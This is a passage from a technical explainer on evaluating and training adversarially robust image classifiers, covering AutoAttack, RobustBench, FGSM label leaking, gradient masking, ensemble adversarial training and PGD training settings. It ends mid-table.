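The network's accuracy is 60% under each attack alone, but it classifies only image 1 correctly under all three, so its robust accuracy is 20%. The attack success rate is 75%, because at least one attack caused a misclassification for three of the four images that the network initially classified correctly.

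Goodfellow (2018), in *New CleverHans Feature*, calls this way of counting attack bundling and treats each random restart as a separate attack. He contrasts it with the common practice of reporting only the strongest single attack, which would give 60% here. The two methods can differ by nearly 100 percentage points. If each of n attacks fools a different one of n images, each attack alone has an error rate of 1/n, while the bundled error rate is 100%. Bundling also saves computation, since a program can stop attacking an image as soon as one attack fools the network.

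Goodfellow's count assumes that an attacker can try many perturbations and use the one that works. This is realistic if the attacker has a copy of the network and can run the attempts privately, but less so if they have to go through a service that might block their account after a few suspicious attempts.

On real networks, the combined figure is usually closer to the accuracy under the strongest attack than it is in the table, because good attacks tend to succeed on the same images. Croce and Hein ran four attacks on the network of Mądry and colleagues and measured accuracies of 44.75%, 44.28%, 44.75% and 53.10%. The combined figure was 44.04%, which is 24 images below the lowest of the four. For a network by Wang and Zhang, the lowest accuracy under a single attack was 31.19% and the combined figure was 29.35%.

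### AutoAttack

These four attacks make up AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein designed to run with the same settings on any network. Researchers had previously chosen the step size and the loss themselves, and a poor choice made a network look more robust than it was.

The first two components use Auto-PGD (APGD), a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. It starts with a step size of 2ε, large enough to cross the whole allowed range, and checks progress at fixed points, which in a 100-step run come after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. APGD halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the best loss has not improved while the step size stayed the same. After halving, it returns to the best point so far. Each step also adds a quarter of the previous one, which smooths the path.

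The first component maximises cross-entropy, which has a numerical weakness. Its gradient with respect to the input is

(p_y − 1) ∇z_y + Σ pᵢ ∇zᵢ, summed over the wrong classes i

where the z are the network's raw class scores, p the probabilities and y the true class. If p_y is so close to 1 that the computer rounds it to 1 and the other probabilities to 0, the gradient is exactly zero and the attack cannot move. A network can reach this state merely by having large scores. With scores of 5, 3 and 1, the true class being first, the loss is 0.14 and the gradient is usable. Multiplying all the scores by 100 changes none of the predictions, but both wrong probabilities become too small for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic to represent.

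Croce and Hein showed this effect on a CIFAR-10 network by Atzmon and colleagues. Nearly every entry of the network's gradient was zero, and ordinary PGD had almost no effect. Dividing the scores by a constant, which also leaves the predictions unchanged, made PGD much more effective.

The second component therefore runs APGD with a different loss, the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

DLR = −(z_y − largest wrong score) / (largest score − third-largest score)

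In the example this is −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = −0.5, and multiplying the scores by 100 leaves it at −0.5. The loss is positive only when the prediction is wrong. AutoAttack uses a targeted form that aims at one wrong class at a time, for the nine wrong classes with the highest scores on the clean image. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so this covers every wrong class.

The new DLR loss strengthened the attack more than APGD's automatic step size did. Averaged over 43 networks, robust accuracy was 54.84% under the best version of ordinary PGD with cross-entropy, 54.00% under APGD with the same loss, and 48.53% under APGD with the untargeted DLR loss.

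The third component, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction, rather than the highest loss within the budget. Croce and Hein include it because, although it also uses gradients, it often works on networks where misleading gradients make other attacks fail. The fourth, Square Attack, doesn't use gradients, so it can still work when they are useless. It changes the input at random and keeps the changes that raise the loss, which it computes from the network's output scores.

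| Component | What it uses | Effort per image | Why it is there |
|---|---|---|---|
| APGD, cross-entropy | gradients | 1 run of 100 steps | removes the need to choose a step size |
| APGD, targeted DLR | gradients | 9 runs of 100 steps | still works when cross-entropy gradients vanish |
| FAB, targeted | gradients | 9 runs of 100 steps | searches for the smallest harmful change |
| Square Attack | output scores | up to 5,000 queries | works without gradients |

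An image that survives everything thus goes through 1,900 gradient-based steps and 5,000 queries, which is why experimenters save AutoAttack for the final test.

Most of the components failed badly on at least one network. The cross-entropy version of APGD left a network by Pang and colleagues with 89.48% accuracy, while the DLR version reduced it to zero. On a network by Xiao and colleagues, FAB found no adversarial examples, but Square Attack cut accuracy from 79.28% to 20.44%. Square Attack left 71.43% accuracy on a network where both versions of APGD left about 2% or less. The targeted DLR attack was the most dependable and was never more than 12 percentage points behind the best of the four.

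AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than originally reported for 48 of 49 networks without random components, and the difference exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 of them. For the remaining network, the original evaluation used PGD with 180 restarts and gave a robust accuracy 0.03 points lower than AutoAttack did. Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as a minimum test for any new defence, not as the strongest possible attack.

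### RobustBench and adaptive attacks

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that applies AutoAttack to networks from many research groups. It fixes the dataset and sets the budget at 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 4/255 for ImageNet. It assumes the attacker knows the whole network. The maintainers run the evaluation themselves instead of relying on the submitted figures.

Croce and colleagues also restrict which networks can enter their leaderboard. A network must generally have non-zero gradients with respect to its input, must give the same output every time for the same image, and must not solve an optimisation problem while classifying. They argue that defences breaking these rules mostly make standard attacks fail without becoming much more robust, and that no standard test evaluates them reliably. They acknowledge that the restrictions could bias the leaderboard, and plan to lift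 them if better tests appear.

Some networks that follow the rules still need an adaptive attack, which a researcher designs for a particular defence. Square Attack helps identify them. It uses less information than the gradient-based attacks, so it should find few errors that they missed. If it lowers the robust accuracy by more than a further 0.2 points, AutoAttack prints a warning, and the leaderboard marks the entry as potentially unreliable. Croce and colleagues chose this rule after studying the network by Xiao and colleagues, for which AutoAttack gave a robust accuracy of 18.50%. Running Square Attack with 30 random restarts instead of one reduced that to 7.40%.

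The RobustBench leaderboard therefore has two columns for robust accuracy, one for AutoAttack and one for the lowest figure anyone has obtained. In April 2026, the top CIFAR-10 entry had 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% robust accuracy in both columns. It is a very large network trained on an additional 300 million synthetic images. The second entry, MeanSparse, adds an extra operation to that same network after training. It scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, 1.6 points above the top entry, but a version of APGD adapted to the extra operation reduced its accuracy to 73.10%, 0.6 points below the top entry.

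These networks score well above the 44% of Mądry and colleagues, but 100% may not be the right ceiling. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), which introduced the top network, also tested people on images perturbed by AutoAttack, and they scored about 90%. The paper attributes their errors to images changed so much that the original label no longer fitted. The assumption that a small change cannot alter what an image shows therefore sometimes fails at a budget of 8/255.

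### How precise is the figure?

A test set is a sample, and a different sample would give a slightly different result. If the robust accuracy is p on n independently drawn images, its standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), and a 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors either way. Near 50%, where this error is largest, the margins are as follows:

| Test images | Standard error | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
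| 10,000 | 0.5 points | ±1.0 point |
| 1,000 | 1.6 points | ±3.1 points |

The full CIFAR-10 test set therefore gives a margin of error of about one point. Croce and Hein used only 1,000 images for ImageNet, so the 27.6% robust accuracy they report for one network has a margin of nearly three points.

Testing two networks on the same images allows a finer comparison than these margins suggest, because only the images on which their results differ matter. The top two RobustBench entries are 0.61 points apart, or 61 images out of 10,000. If their results differed on 400 images and the networks were equally good, chance would usually produce a gap of less than about 40 images. Researchers make this comparison possible when they publish the result for each image, not just the total.

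The confidence interval accounts only for sampling error, which can make measured robust accuracy too high or too low. A weak attack can only make it too high, and testing on more images does not correct this.

A robust accuracy figure describes a single trained network. Training involves random choices, including the initial weights, the order of the images and any random starts in the attack, and a program generates all of them from a number called the seed. A new seed gives a different network, which may be much less robust. A claim about a training method therefore needs several training runs with different seeds, and should report both the mean and the spread of their robust accuracy.

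Repeated runs are especially important for FGSM-style training, because a sudden collapse may affect some runs and not others. Pan and Yao trained CIFAR-10 networks three times with a single-step method called ELLE. Their mean accuracy under AutoAttack was 32.46%, with a standard deviation of 25.27 points, compared with 0.08 points for their PGD training. Two ELLE runs near 47% and one near 3% would produce these figures, in which case the mean would be far from all three results.

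Three runs can be too few to detect an occasional failure. If a method collapses in one run out of five, the chance of seeing no collapse in three independent runs is 0.8³, or about 51%.

### A current protocol: the FastAT Benchmark

Pan and Yao's FastAT Benchmark, from April 2026, applies most of these rules to fast training methods. Before training, they set aside 1,000 images each for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 2,000 for Tiny-ImageNet. They train every network for 100 epochs and keep the checkpoint with the highest validation accuracy under 10-step PGD. Then they test it against PGD with 10, 20 and 50 steps, AutoAttack, and CR Attack, a constraint-relaxation attack they published with three colleagues in 2025. They repeat the whole procedure with seeds 0, 1 and 2 and report the mean and standard deviation.

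Within each dataset, all methods share the same architecture, optimiser and data augmentation, and none may use extra images. The RobustBench leaderboard allows these to differ, so a higher score there may come from a larger network or more data instead of a better training method. It is unclear whether every method uses weight averaging, which evaluates a running average of the weights from training. Pan and Yao state that they apply it to every method, but they also list PGD training with and without it as separate entries, about six points apart on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack.

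Running several final attacks was worthwhile because PGD alone would have greatly overstated the robustness of the three ELLE networks. They averaged 47.19% accuracy against 50-step PGD, nearly 15 points more than against AutoAttack. Accuracy under CR Attack was usually within a few tenths of a point of accuracy under AutoAttack, but the ELLE networks averaged 39.77% against CR Attack, about seven points more than against AutoAttack.

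The benchmark reports accuracy under each attack separately and does not count the images classified correctly under all of them, so its headline figure can be too high. For PGD training on CIFAR-100, mean accuracy was 21.44% under AutoAttack and 20.81% under CR Attack. The share of images classified correctly under both attacks is at most 20.81%, and may be lower if the two attacks caused errors on different images.

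## Why can FGSM training report high robustness that is not there?

A network trained on FGSM examples can do well against FGSM without being robust. In an extreme case, Kurakin and colleagues trained Inception v3 on FGSM examples and tested it on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. The network classified 76.6% of the clean images correctly, and 87.0% after FGSM had changed their pixels by up to 16 brightness levels.

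Robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy, so the 87.0% does not measure robustness. The attack had turned at least 5,200 wrong answers into right ones. When the researchers both trained and tested with the one-step attack towards the least likely class, the result looked normal, with 77.3% accuracy on clean images and 72.0% on attacked ones.

### How an attack can leak the label

FGSM needs the true label to compute its gradient, so the perturbation depends on that label. Kurakin and colleagues believe that a single step changes the image so simply and predictably that the network learns to recognise the change and infer the label from it. They call this label leaking.

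For example, suppose a classifier separates two classes, A and B, and brightening one particular pixel in a clean image always makes A more probable. FGSM then darkens that pixel in images of A and brightens it in images of B. If the clean values are all multiples of 0.1 and ε is 0.03, an attacked value of 0.47 must come from an image of A and a value of 0.53 from an image of B. A network could learn to classify the images by that last digit alone. Real pixel values are less tidy, but FGSM changes thousands of them at once, and each change may reveal a little about the label. If the attack used the network's own prediction instead of the true label, the changes would reveal only that prediction.

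Kurakin and colleagues count a label as leaked if the network correctly classifies an image attacked using the true label but misclassifies the corresponding image attacked without it. Leaking disappeared when they used attacks without the true label. It also disappeared with iterative attacks, presumably because their perturbations are more varied and harder to recognise.

Label leaking does not always raise accuracy under attack above clean accuracy. The MNIST network that Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy trained on FGSM examples leaked at most 79 of 10,000 labels at a budget of 0.3. The attack caused many more errors than that, so accuracy under attack stayed below clean accuracy and nobody had noticed the leak.

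### The true label in testing and in training

For testing, Kurakin and colleagues recommend running FGSM with the class that the network predicts instead of the true label. This changes the attack only on images that the network already misclassifies. On all other images the two labels are the same, so both versions of FGSM produce the same perturbation. The change therefore removes the impossible gain over clean accuracy, but it cannot expose any other weakness that FGSM misses.

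The same replacement works badly in training. The researchers compared several one-step methods after 90,000 training steps, using FGSM with the true label as the test attack for all the networks in this table:

| Training examples | Clean accuracy | FGSM, ε = 2 | FGSM, ε = 8 | FGSM, ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8% | 40.7% | 37.9% | 36.7% |
| FGSM with the true label | 74.9% | 79.3% | 85.3% | 83.2% |
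| FGSM with the predicted label | 76.4% | 43.2% | 40.9% | 40.0% |
| One step to make the prediction less certain | 76.4% | 62.8% | 59.5% | 54.8% |
| One step towards a random class | 76.4% | 73.0% | 76.5% | 72.5% |
| One step towards the least likely class | 76.3% | 72.9% | 76.2% | 72.2% |

Training with the predicted label raised accuracy at ε = 8 by only three points over no adversarial training. This is surprising, since the predicted and true labels agree on every training image that the network classifies correctly. Kurakin and colleagues therefore recommend training on examples that target a random class or the least likely one. Both methods gave high accuracy under attack and lowered clean accuracy by at most half a point, compared with 1.9 points for FGSM with the true label.

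The table uses a test attack that the researchers advise against, and leaking probably inflates more than one row. The network trained towards random classes scored 76.5% at ε = 8, slightly above its clean accuracy, although its training attack never used the true label. But leaking cannot account for most of the improvement, because the least-likely-class network also reached about 74% when the researchers trained it for longer and tested it with an attack that did not use the true label.

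### Resistance to one step does not carry over

Kurakin and colleagues then tested a network trained on least-likely-class examples against two iterative attacks, which take many small steps. One was BIM, and the other was a method that moves towards the least likely class.

| Test attack | Budget | No adversarial training | Trained on one-step examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIM | 2 | 31.4% | 30.0% |
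| BIM | 16 | 25.9% | 23.2% |
| Iterative, towards the least likely class | 2 | 23.3% | 29.1% |
| Iterative, towards the least likely class | 16 | 0.7% | 1.5% |

Adversarial training made the network slightly less accurate under BIM. It helped somewhat against the targeted iterative attack at the smallest budget, but at ε = 16 the adversarially trained network's accuracy was almost zero. Under the one-step version of that attack at the same budget, its accuracy was about 74%.

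With twice as many filters in each layer, accuracy under one-step attacks came close to clean accuracy, but no network came close under iterative attacks. Label leaking cannot explain this gap, because the least-likely-class attack does not use the true label.

### Gradient masking

Tramèr and colleagues traced the gap to the training goal. One-step training replaces the worst-case loss with the loss on a single attacked image. A network can make that loss small by classifying every image within the budget correctly, which is what the researcher wants. It can also do so if its loss curves sharply around each clean image, so that the gradient there leads the attack to a harmless perturbation. In that case

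L(θ, x′, y) is far below the maximum of L(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

where x′ is the one-step adversarial image. Tramèr and colleagues call this solution a degenerate minimum. It is possible because the weights determine both the predictions and the gradient that the attack follows. They compare it to reward hacking, where a system achieves its formal objective in a way that its designer did not intend. The general name for gradients that hide damaging perturbations is gradient masking.

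An example with one input shows the effect. Let d be the change to the input, with a budget of 1, and let the loss be 1 + d − 2c, where c is d clipped to the range −0.1 to 0.1. The loss falls as d increases from −0.1 to 0.1, but rises with d everywhere else. FGSM uses the slope at d = 0, so it moves to d = −1 and lowers the loss from 1 to 0.2. It misses the damaging change at d = 1, where the loss is 1.8, because the gradient at the clean input points away from it.

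Tramèr and colleagues looked for this behaviour in the Inception v3 network that Kurakin and colleagues had trained on least-likely-class examples. The one-step attack reached on average 19% of an iterative attack's loss on an ordinary Inception v3, and 7% on the adversarially trained network. The average cosine similarity between one-step and iterative perturbations fell from 0.13 to 0.02. The average length of the gradient rose from 0.10 to 0.17, so the loss had not simply become flat. Plots of the loss around individual images showed sharp curvature close to the clean image.

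Removing the true label from training did not prevent masking. In their MNIST experiments, Tramèr and colleagues trained on FGSM examples made with the predicted label to avoid label leaking. In one convolutional network, FGSM's loss as a share of the iterative attack's loss still fell from 17% to roughly zero. In a network without convolutions, which remained closer to linear, the share fell from 49% to 16%.

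### Attacks that avoid the misleading gradient

An attacker can avoid a misleading gradient by computing the perturbation on another network and applying it to the target, which researchers call a transfer attack. Tramèr and colleagues also devised an attack that takes a random step before it computes the gradient:

x̃ = x + α · r, and then x′ = x̃ + (ε − α) · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x̃, y))

Each entry of r is randomly +1 or −1, and they set α to half of ε. This attack, which they call R+FGSM, needs only one gradient. For ImageNet they used the version that moves towards the least likely class. The table gives error rates on 10,000 test images with a budget of 16/256. A higher error rate means a more successful attack. Inception ResNet v2 is a larger network from the same family.

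| Attack | Inception v3, ordinary | Inception v3, adversarially trained | Inception ResNet v2, ordinary | Inception ResNet v2, adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step, target's own gradient | 69.6% | 26.6% | 50.7% | 21.4% |
| One step, gradient from an ordinary Inception v4 | 43.8% | 36.3% | 38.0% | 31.0% |
| Random step, then one gradient step | 80.0% | 64.8% | 56.3% | 37.5% |
| Two gradient steps | 86.3% | 58.3% | 69.9% | 41.6% |

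Access to the target's gradient should help an attacker, and on the ordinary networks it did. But on the adversarially trained networks, the transferred perturbations caused about ten points more error than those made with the target's own gradient, which is strong evidence of gradient masking.

The adversarially trained network also produced weaker attacks on other networks. Perturbations made on the ordinary Inception v3 gave Inception v4 an error rate of 39.2%, while those made on the adversarially trained version gave 31.1%. Training had therefore made the attack itself worse, because if the network had only learned to resist the attack, its perturbations should still have worked on a network without that training.

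The random step raised the error rate of the adversarially trained Inception v3 from 26.6% to 64.8%, and the resulting attack caused more errors than one with two gradient steps. Near the clean image, a step in a random direction therefore helped the attack more than a step along the network's gradient. The one-input example shows how this can happen. A random step of half the budget reaches d = 0.5 or d = −0.5, where the gradient points toward d = 1. The gradient step then ends at d = 1, with a loss of 1.8, or back at d = 0, with a loss of 1. An attack with two gradient steps of 0.5 moves to d = −0.5 and then returns to d = 0, so it gains nothing.

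Training on R+FGSM examples did not solve the problem in the one test that Tramèr and colleagues describe. Their MNIST network classified more than 90% of R+FGSM images correctly, but only 18.0% of images from a 20-step PGD attack.

Input dropout, which randomly deletes some of the input pixels during training, worked better for one MNIST architecture. It raised the FGSM-trained network's error rate under FGSM from 4.3% to 11.6% but lowered it under R+FGSM from 40.6% to 11.1%, so the FGSM figure was no longer misleading. Input dropout barely helped the other architectures.

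### Ensemble adversarial training

Tramèr and colleagues proposed ensemble adversarial training as a defence. For each minibatch, the perturbations are computed on a randomly chosen network, either the one being trained or one of several previously trained networks that stay fixed. Training cannot weaken the attacks from the fixed networks, because those networks' gradients do not depend on the weights being updated.

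The researchers tested the defence with 20 attacks transferred from networks not used in training. For Inception ResNet v2, the highest error rate across these attacks was 34.5% after ordinary one-step training and 27.0% after ensemble training. The error rate on clean images rose only from 19.8% to 20.2%. For Inception v3, the highest error rate across the attacks fell from 40.8% to 34.0% with two fixed networks and 33.4% with three.

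Ensemble training reduced masking, but it did not protect against an attacker with access to the network's weights. Tramèr and colleagues report that iterative attacks and the random-step attack caused about as many errors as before. They present the method as a defence against attackers who must generate their examples on other networks.

The defence initially did well in that role. In the first round of a 2017 competition, where the attackers did not have its weights, the Inception ResNet v2 network came first of 70 entries. It classified 95.3% of attacked images correctly, but the organisers had chosen easy test images. Tramèr and colleagues then released the weights, and most of the top entries in the final built on their network. One of these, which randomly altered each image before classifying it, kept at least 53.6% accuracy against every submitted attack. The overall winner had the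 best average accuracy, 95.3%, but fell to 11.8% against some attacks.

Tests by other groups gave weaker support. *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (Na, Ko and Mukhopadhyay, 2017) trained 110-layer networks on CIFAR-10. When BIM could change each pixel by only 4 brightness levels, accuracy was 9.2% after plain one-step training and 21.1% after ensemble training. The paper's own method, cascade training, adds BIM examples made on a network that has already been adversarially trained. With an added penalty on differences between the network's internal responses to clean and attacked images, accuracy reached 42.5%.

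Na and colleagues also found that the ensemble-trained network was weaker against attacks transferred from another ensemble-trained network. At a budget of 16, it classified 77.9% of BIM images correctly when they came from an undefended network, but only 55.8% when they came from another ensemble-trained one. Tramèr and colleagues assume that an attacker without the weights may still know the training procedure, so such an attacker could train a similar network. They had found no such vulnerability between two of their own ensemble-trained ImageNet networks, so the size of the problem seems to depend on the dataset and the attack.

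*Gray-box Adversarial Training* (Vivek, Mopuri and Babu, 2018) tested networks on FGSM images made with versions saved after each training epoch, and took the lowest accuracy. FGSM-trained networks were more vulnerable to images from their own early versions than to images from the final one, as would be expected from gradient masking. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the lowest accuracy was 56.1% after plain FGSM training and between 54.0% and 56.1% after ensemble training. At 16/255, it was 22.9% after plain FGSM training and between 31.0% and 34.8% after ensemble training, although the ensemble-trained networks were larger. On CIFAR-100 at 8/255, it was 44.0% after plain FGSM training and at most 37.4% after ensemble training.

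### Is label leaking really a trace of the label?

Na and colleagues dispute the original explanation of label leaking and regard leaking as a natural result of any one-step adversarial training. Their network, trained only on least-likely-class examples, classified 95.2% of FGSM images correctly at a budget of 16, compared with 92.3% of clean images. But the FGSM test attack used the true label. Under the least-likely-class attack, which does not, accuracy was 90.7%, below the clean figure. The experiment therefore shows that leaking can occur when the training attack doesn't use true labels, but not that it can occur when neither attack uses them.

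Their explanation relies on the shape of the loss. They compared the gradient at a clean image with the gradient at its FGSM version and found a slight negative correlation on average for changes of about 1 to 3 brightness levels. Moving further along the original direction would then lower the loss, as FGSM does in the one-input example. The evidence is modest because the average covers only 128 images and the results varied widely between them.

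Both explanations predict that leaking disappears when the attack does not use the true label. If FGSM overshoots and lowers the loss for the label it was given, using the true label can correct a wrong prediction, while using the wrong prediction as the label only makes the network more confident in it. So the disappearance that Kurakin and colleagues observed doesn't show that the network recognises a pattern.

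*Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) attributes label leaking to overfitting on the restricted set of examples that FGSM produces, and notes that leaking does not occur in PGD training. Kurakin and colleagues similarly hold that iterative perturbations are too varied for a model to recognise.

Recent work mostly favours the explanation that one-step adversarial examples carry a trace of the label, but it studies networks that have suddenly lost their robustness to multi-step attacks during one-step training. *Mitigating Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training via Label Information Elimination* reports that, after such a collapse, label information from some images can carry over to others. This supports a recognisable pattern more than a bend in the loss, because a bend around one image would not obviously affect another.

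In *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compare these patterns to backdoor triggers, which are marks planted in training data to make a network give a chosen answer. One of their collapsed CIFAR-10 networks classified 76.62% of FGSM images correctly and 0.00% of images from 10-step PGD. They argue that the network's perturbations contain a component specific to each class. That component must be subtle, because they found that the overall distributions of perturbations for different classes overlapped after the collapse. A trace of the label in the perturbations is therefore a plausible explanation for the high FGSM accuracy of collapsed networks, but how much it contributed to the original ImageNet result is unclear.

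### The case for keeping the true label

Vivek and colleagues rejected the advice to train without the true label because, they argue, adversarial training needs strong attacks. They found that FGSM with the true label was stronger than one-step attacks towards a random or least likely class. This held on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, for undefended networks and networks trained on each of the three attacks.

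The ranking does not hold on every dataset. On ImageNet, the least-likely-class attack cut an undefended network's accuracy to between 27% and 31%, while FGSM cut it to between 31% and 37%. An attack's strength against an undefended network is also a poor guide to its value in training, because training can weaken the attack.

Vivek and colleagues' training method uses true-label FGSM and adds FGSM examples made on earlier saved versions of the network. Its lowest accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 was 79.3%, higher than the 73.71% of the top RobustBench entry in April 2026, but the test used only one-step attacks. On CIFAR-100, accuracy rose from 65.4% to 67.4% when the budget doubled from 8/255 to 16/255. True robust accuracy cannot rise with the budget, because a larger budget still allows every smaller change, so the attack must have missed damaging perturbations at 16/255.

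## Does training on iterative examples solve the problem?

A network can do well in FGSM training by making a single gradient step harmless. This is harder against an attack that recomputes the gradient after every small step, so iterative examples are a natural choice for training. Kurakin and colleagues made the first attempt on a large dataset, ImageNet, in 2016, but the network did not become robust and its clean accuracy fell significantly. They described the attempt in a few sentences, without settings or figures, and suggested that much larger networks might be necessary. A year later, Mądry and colleagues trained on PGD examples and obtained networks that kept 89.3% accuracy on MNIST and 45.8% on CIFAR-10 under their strongest attacks.

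### Ordinary, FGSM and PGD training compared

Mądry and colleagues trained two sizes of ResNet on CIFAR-10, one with layers ten times as wide as the other's, and attacked every network with a budget of 8/255. The last column gives each network's final loss on the kind of examples it was trained on.

| Training examples | Network | Clean accuracy | Under FGSM | Under PGD | Training loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
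| Clean | simple | 92.7% | 27.5% | 0.8% | 0.0036 |
| Clean | wide | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% | 0.0037 |
| FGSM | simple | 87.4% | 90.9% | 0.0% | 0.0115 |
| FGSM | wide | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% | 0.0056 |
| PGD | simple | 79.4% | 51.7% | 43.7% | 1.11 |
| PGD | wide | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% | 0.0218 |

Both FGSM-trained networks did better on FGSM images than on clean ones, a sign of label leaking, and got every PGD image wrong. PGD training gave much lower accuracy on FGSM images but real resistance to PGD. FGSM starts from the clean image and PGD from a random point near it, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the starting point from that of the number of steps.

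Transfer attacks suggest that the PGD-trained network's robustness was not due only to gradient masking. The network correctly classified 64.2% of PGD images generated using an independently trained copy, and 86.0% of those generated using an ordinarily trained network. Attacks that used its own gradient reduced its accuracy further, as expected without gradient masking. In contrast, the transferred attack was the stronger one on the ImageNet networks Tramèr and colleagues tested, which were trained on FGSM-style examples.

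Greater capacity helped mainly with clean accuracy. PGD training lowered accuracy on clean images by 13.3 points for the simple network and 7.9 for the wide one, but under PGD attack the wide network was only 2.1 points more accurate than the simple one. On MNIST, Mądry and colleagues started from a network with 2 and 4 filters in its two convolutional layers and repeatedly doubled its size. Under PGD training, the small versions predicted the same class for every image, even though ordinary training worked on them. Their explanation is that a robust classifier needs a more complicated boundary because it has to separate the whole box of allowed changes around each image, not just the images themselves.

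The MNIST result is partly due to the dataset. The first layer of the robust network learned to threshold its input pixels. Since MNIST pixels are almost all black or white, a change of 0.3 leaves the dark ones below 0.5 and the light ones above it, so a threshold can remove most of the perturbation. Thresholding doesn't work this way on photographs, so the CIFAR-10 figures are a better guide to what PGD training achieves.

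### Why did the ImageNet attempt fail?

The two groups worked under very different conditions. The middle column lists Kurakin and colleagues' standard settings, though their failed runs may have differed in some details.

| | Kurakin's ImageNet work | Mądry's CIFAR-10 work |
|---|---|---|
| Classes | 1,000 | 10 |
| Network | Inception v3 | widened ResNet |
| Adversarial share of batch | half the images, 23% of the loss weight | all |
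| Budget | drawn for each image, from 0 to 16 | 8 |
| Starting point | clean image | random |
| Steps | up to 20, of size 1 | 7, of size 2 |

ImageNet itself is not the obstacle, because the network that Xie and Yuille trained only on adversarial images stayed fairly robust there.

Batch composition is the cause with the best experimental support. Xie and Yuille found that mixing in clean images nearly halved robust accuracy when clean and adversarial images shared normalisation statistics, and that also shortening the training attack removed almost all the robust accuracy that remained. Mixing is not always harmful, though. In *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018) trained the same type of small MNIST network as Mądry's group on mixed batches and measured 93.2% accuracy under 40-step PGD, the same accuracy Mądry's group had reported for training on PGD images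 alone.

The random start is a popular explanation, but there is less evidence for it. Kannan and colleagues credit it with making Mądry's defence more successful, but they did not test it separately. Their ImageNet experiment counts against it as a complete explanation, because Inception v3 trained on mixed batches with randomly started PGD had only 3.9% accuracy under their most damaging attack, compared with 1.5% for Kurakin's one-step training. None of these experiments shows whether a random start is necessary.

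Kannan and colleagues raised the figure to 27.9% with adversarial logit pairing, which penalises differences between the class scores of a clean image and its adversarial version, but their attacks took at most ten steps. When Xie and Yuille reimplemented the method, it scored 23.0% against 2,000 steps, and its accuracy was still falling as the attack grew longer. They considered their result much stronger than the original and attributed the difference mainly to training parameters. Such ordinary settings could also have contributed to the 2016 failure.

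Kurakin's conjecture that the network was too small has partial support. Xie and Yuille found that robustness kept improving substantially as they added layers, up to a 638-layer ResNet, although extra depth barely helps ordinary classification. This suggests that capacity helps, but it doesn't show that Inception v3 had too little. The effect of the budget on the failed runs is also conjecture.

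The most likely explanation is that clean images distorted the normalisation statistics and the training attack was too short to compensate. This is still an inference, because none of these studies reran the 2016 recipe while changing one setting at a time.

### Choosing the steps and the starting point

Step size and step count together limit how much a pixel can change. Kurakin and colleagues ran BIM for min(ε + 4, 1.25ε) steps of one brightness level each. At ε = 8 this gives 10 steps, so a pixel can change by at most 10 levels. Reaching the limit of ε from the clean image takes 8 steps, and the other two allow for one step in the wrong direction and one to undo it.

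The same rule doesn't let pixels move far enough from a random start. If the starting value is uniform between −ε and +ε, the distance to the edge in the direction of the gradient's sign is uniform between 0 and 2ε. Moving ten levels is then enough to reach that edge for only 62.5% of pixels, even if the gradient never changes sign. The table applies this calculation to several training attacks.

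| Training attack | Budget | Steps × size | Total movement / budget | Pixels that can reach the favoured edge from a random start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurakin's rule | 8 | 10 × 1 | 1.25 | 62.5% |
| Mądry, MNIST | 0.3 | 40 × 0.01 | 1.33 | 67% |
| Mądry, CIFAR-10 | 8 | 7 × 2 | 1.75 | 87.5% |
| Xie and Yuille, ImageNet | 16 | 30 × 1 | 1.88 | 94% |

For some of their tests, Mądry and colleagues used 100 steps of size 2.5ε/100. The total movement of 2.5ε lets a pixel cross the whole allowed range and still have some movement left to adjust its position. Someone who changes the number of steps should therefore change the step size too, or the attack with fewer steps will be weaker simply because it can't move pixels as far. Very large steps jump between the edges of the allowed range and miss maxima in between.

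Adding steps helps less once the attack can cross the perturbation range. In repeated runs by Mądry and colleagues, the loss levelled off after a few steps. Xie and Yuille's adversarial-only network performed only slightly worse when they cut the training attack from 30 steps to 5. Each extra step adds a forward-backward pass, so around ten steps is a sensible compromise. A larger network can also make up for a weaker attack. On ImageNet with a perturbation budget of 4, Shafahi and colleagues found that a ResNet-50 trained on two-step PGD examples beat one trained with the "free" method by about 4.5 points but took 3.4 times as long to train. Free training of the larger ResNet-152 reduced the gap to less than half a point.

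The starting point matters most when the gradient at the clean image is misleading. In the earlier example of a masked loss, 1 + d − 2c with c equal to d clipped between −0.1 and 0.1, BIM with steps of 0.25 moves from d = 0 to d = −0.25, where the slope is positive, so the next step returns it to 0. It repeats these two steps indefinitely and never reaches the loss of 1.8 at d = 1. PGD reaches it whenever its random start is above 0.1. This is a good reason to prefer random starts in training, although the example doesn't show how often the problem occurs.

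### Robust overfitting

The wide PGD-trained network in Mądry's comparison had a training loss of 0.0218, which corresponds to a probability of about 98% for the true class on attacked training images. But it classified fewer than half of the attacked test images correctly, because it had largely memorised how to resist attacks on its training set.

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) tracked this gap through training in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*. They repeated Mądry's CIFAR-10 experiment, lowering the learning rate at epochs 100 and 150, and measured accuracy under 10-step PGD throughout. Robust test accuracy peaked at 56.8% shortly after the learning rate first dropped, then fell to 48.6% while the training loss kept falling. They named this robust overfitting and found it on four datasets, including SVHN, a set of house number photographs.

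| Dataset | Budget | Best checkpoint | End of training | Drop in points |
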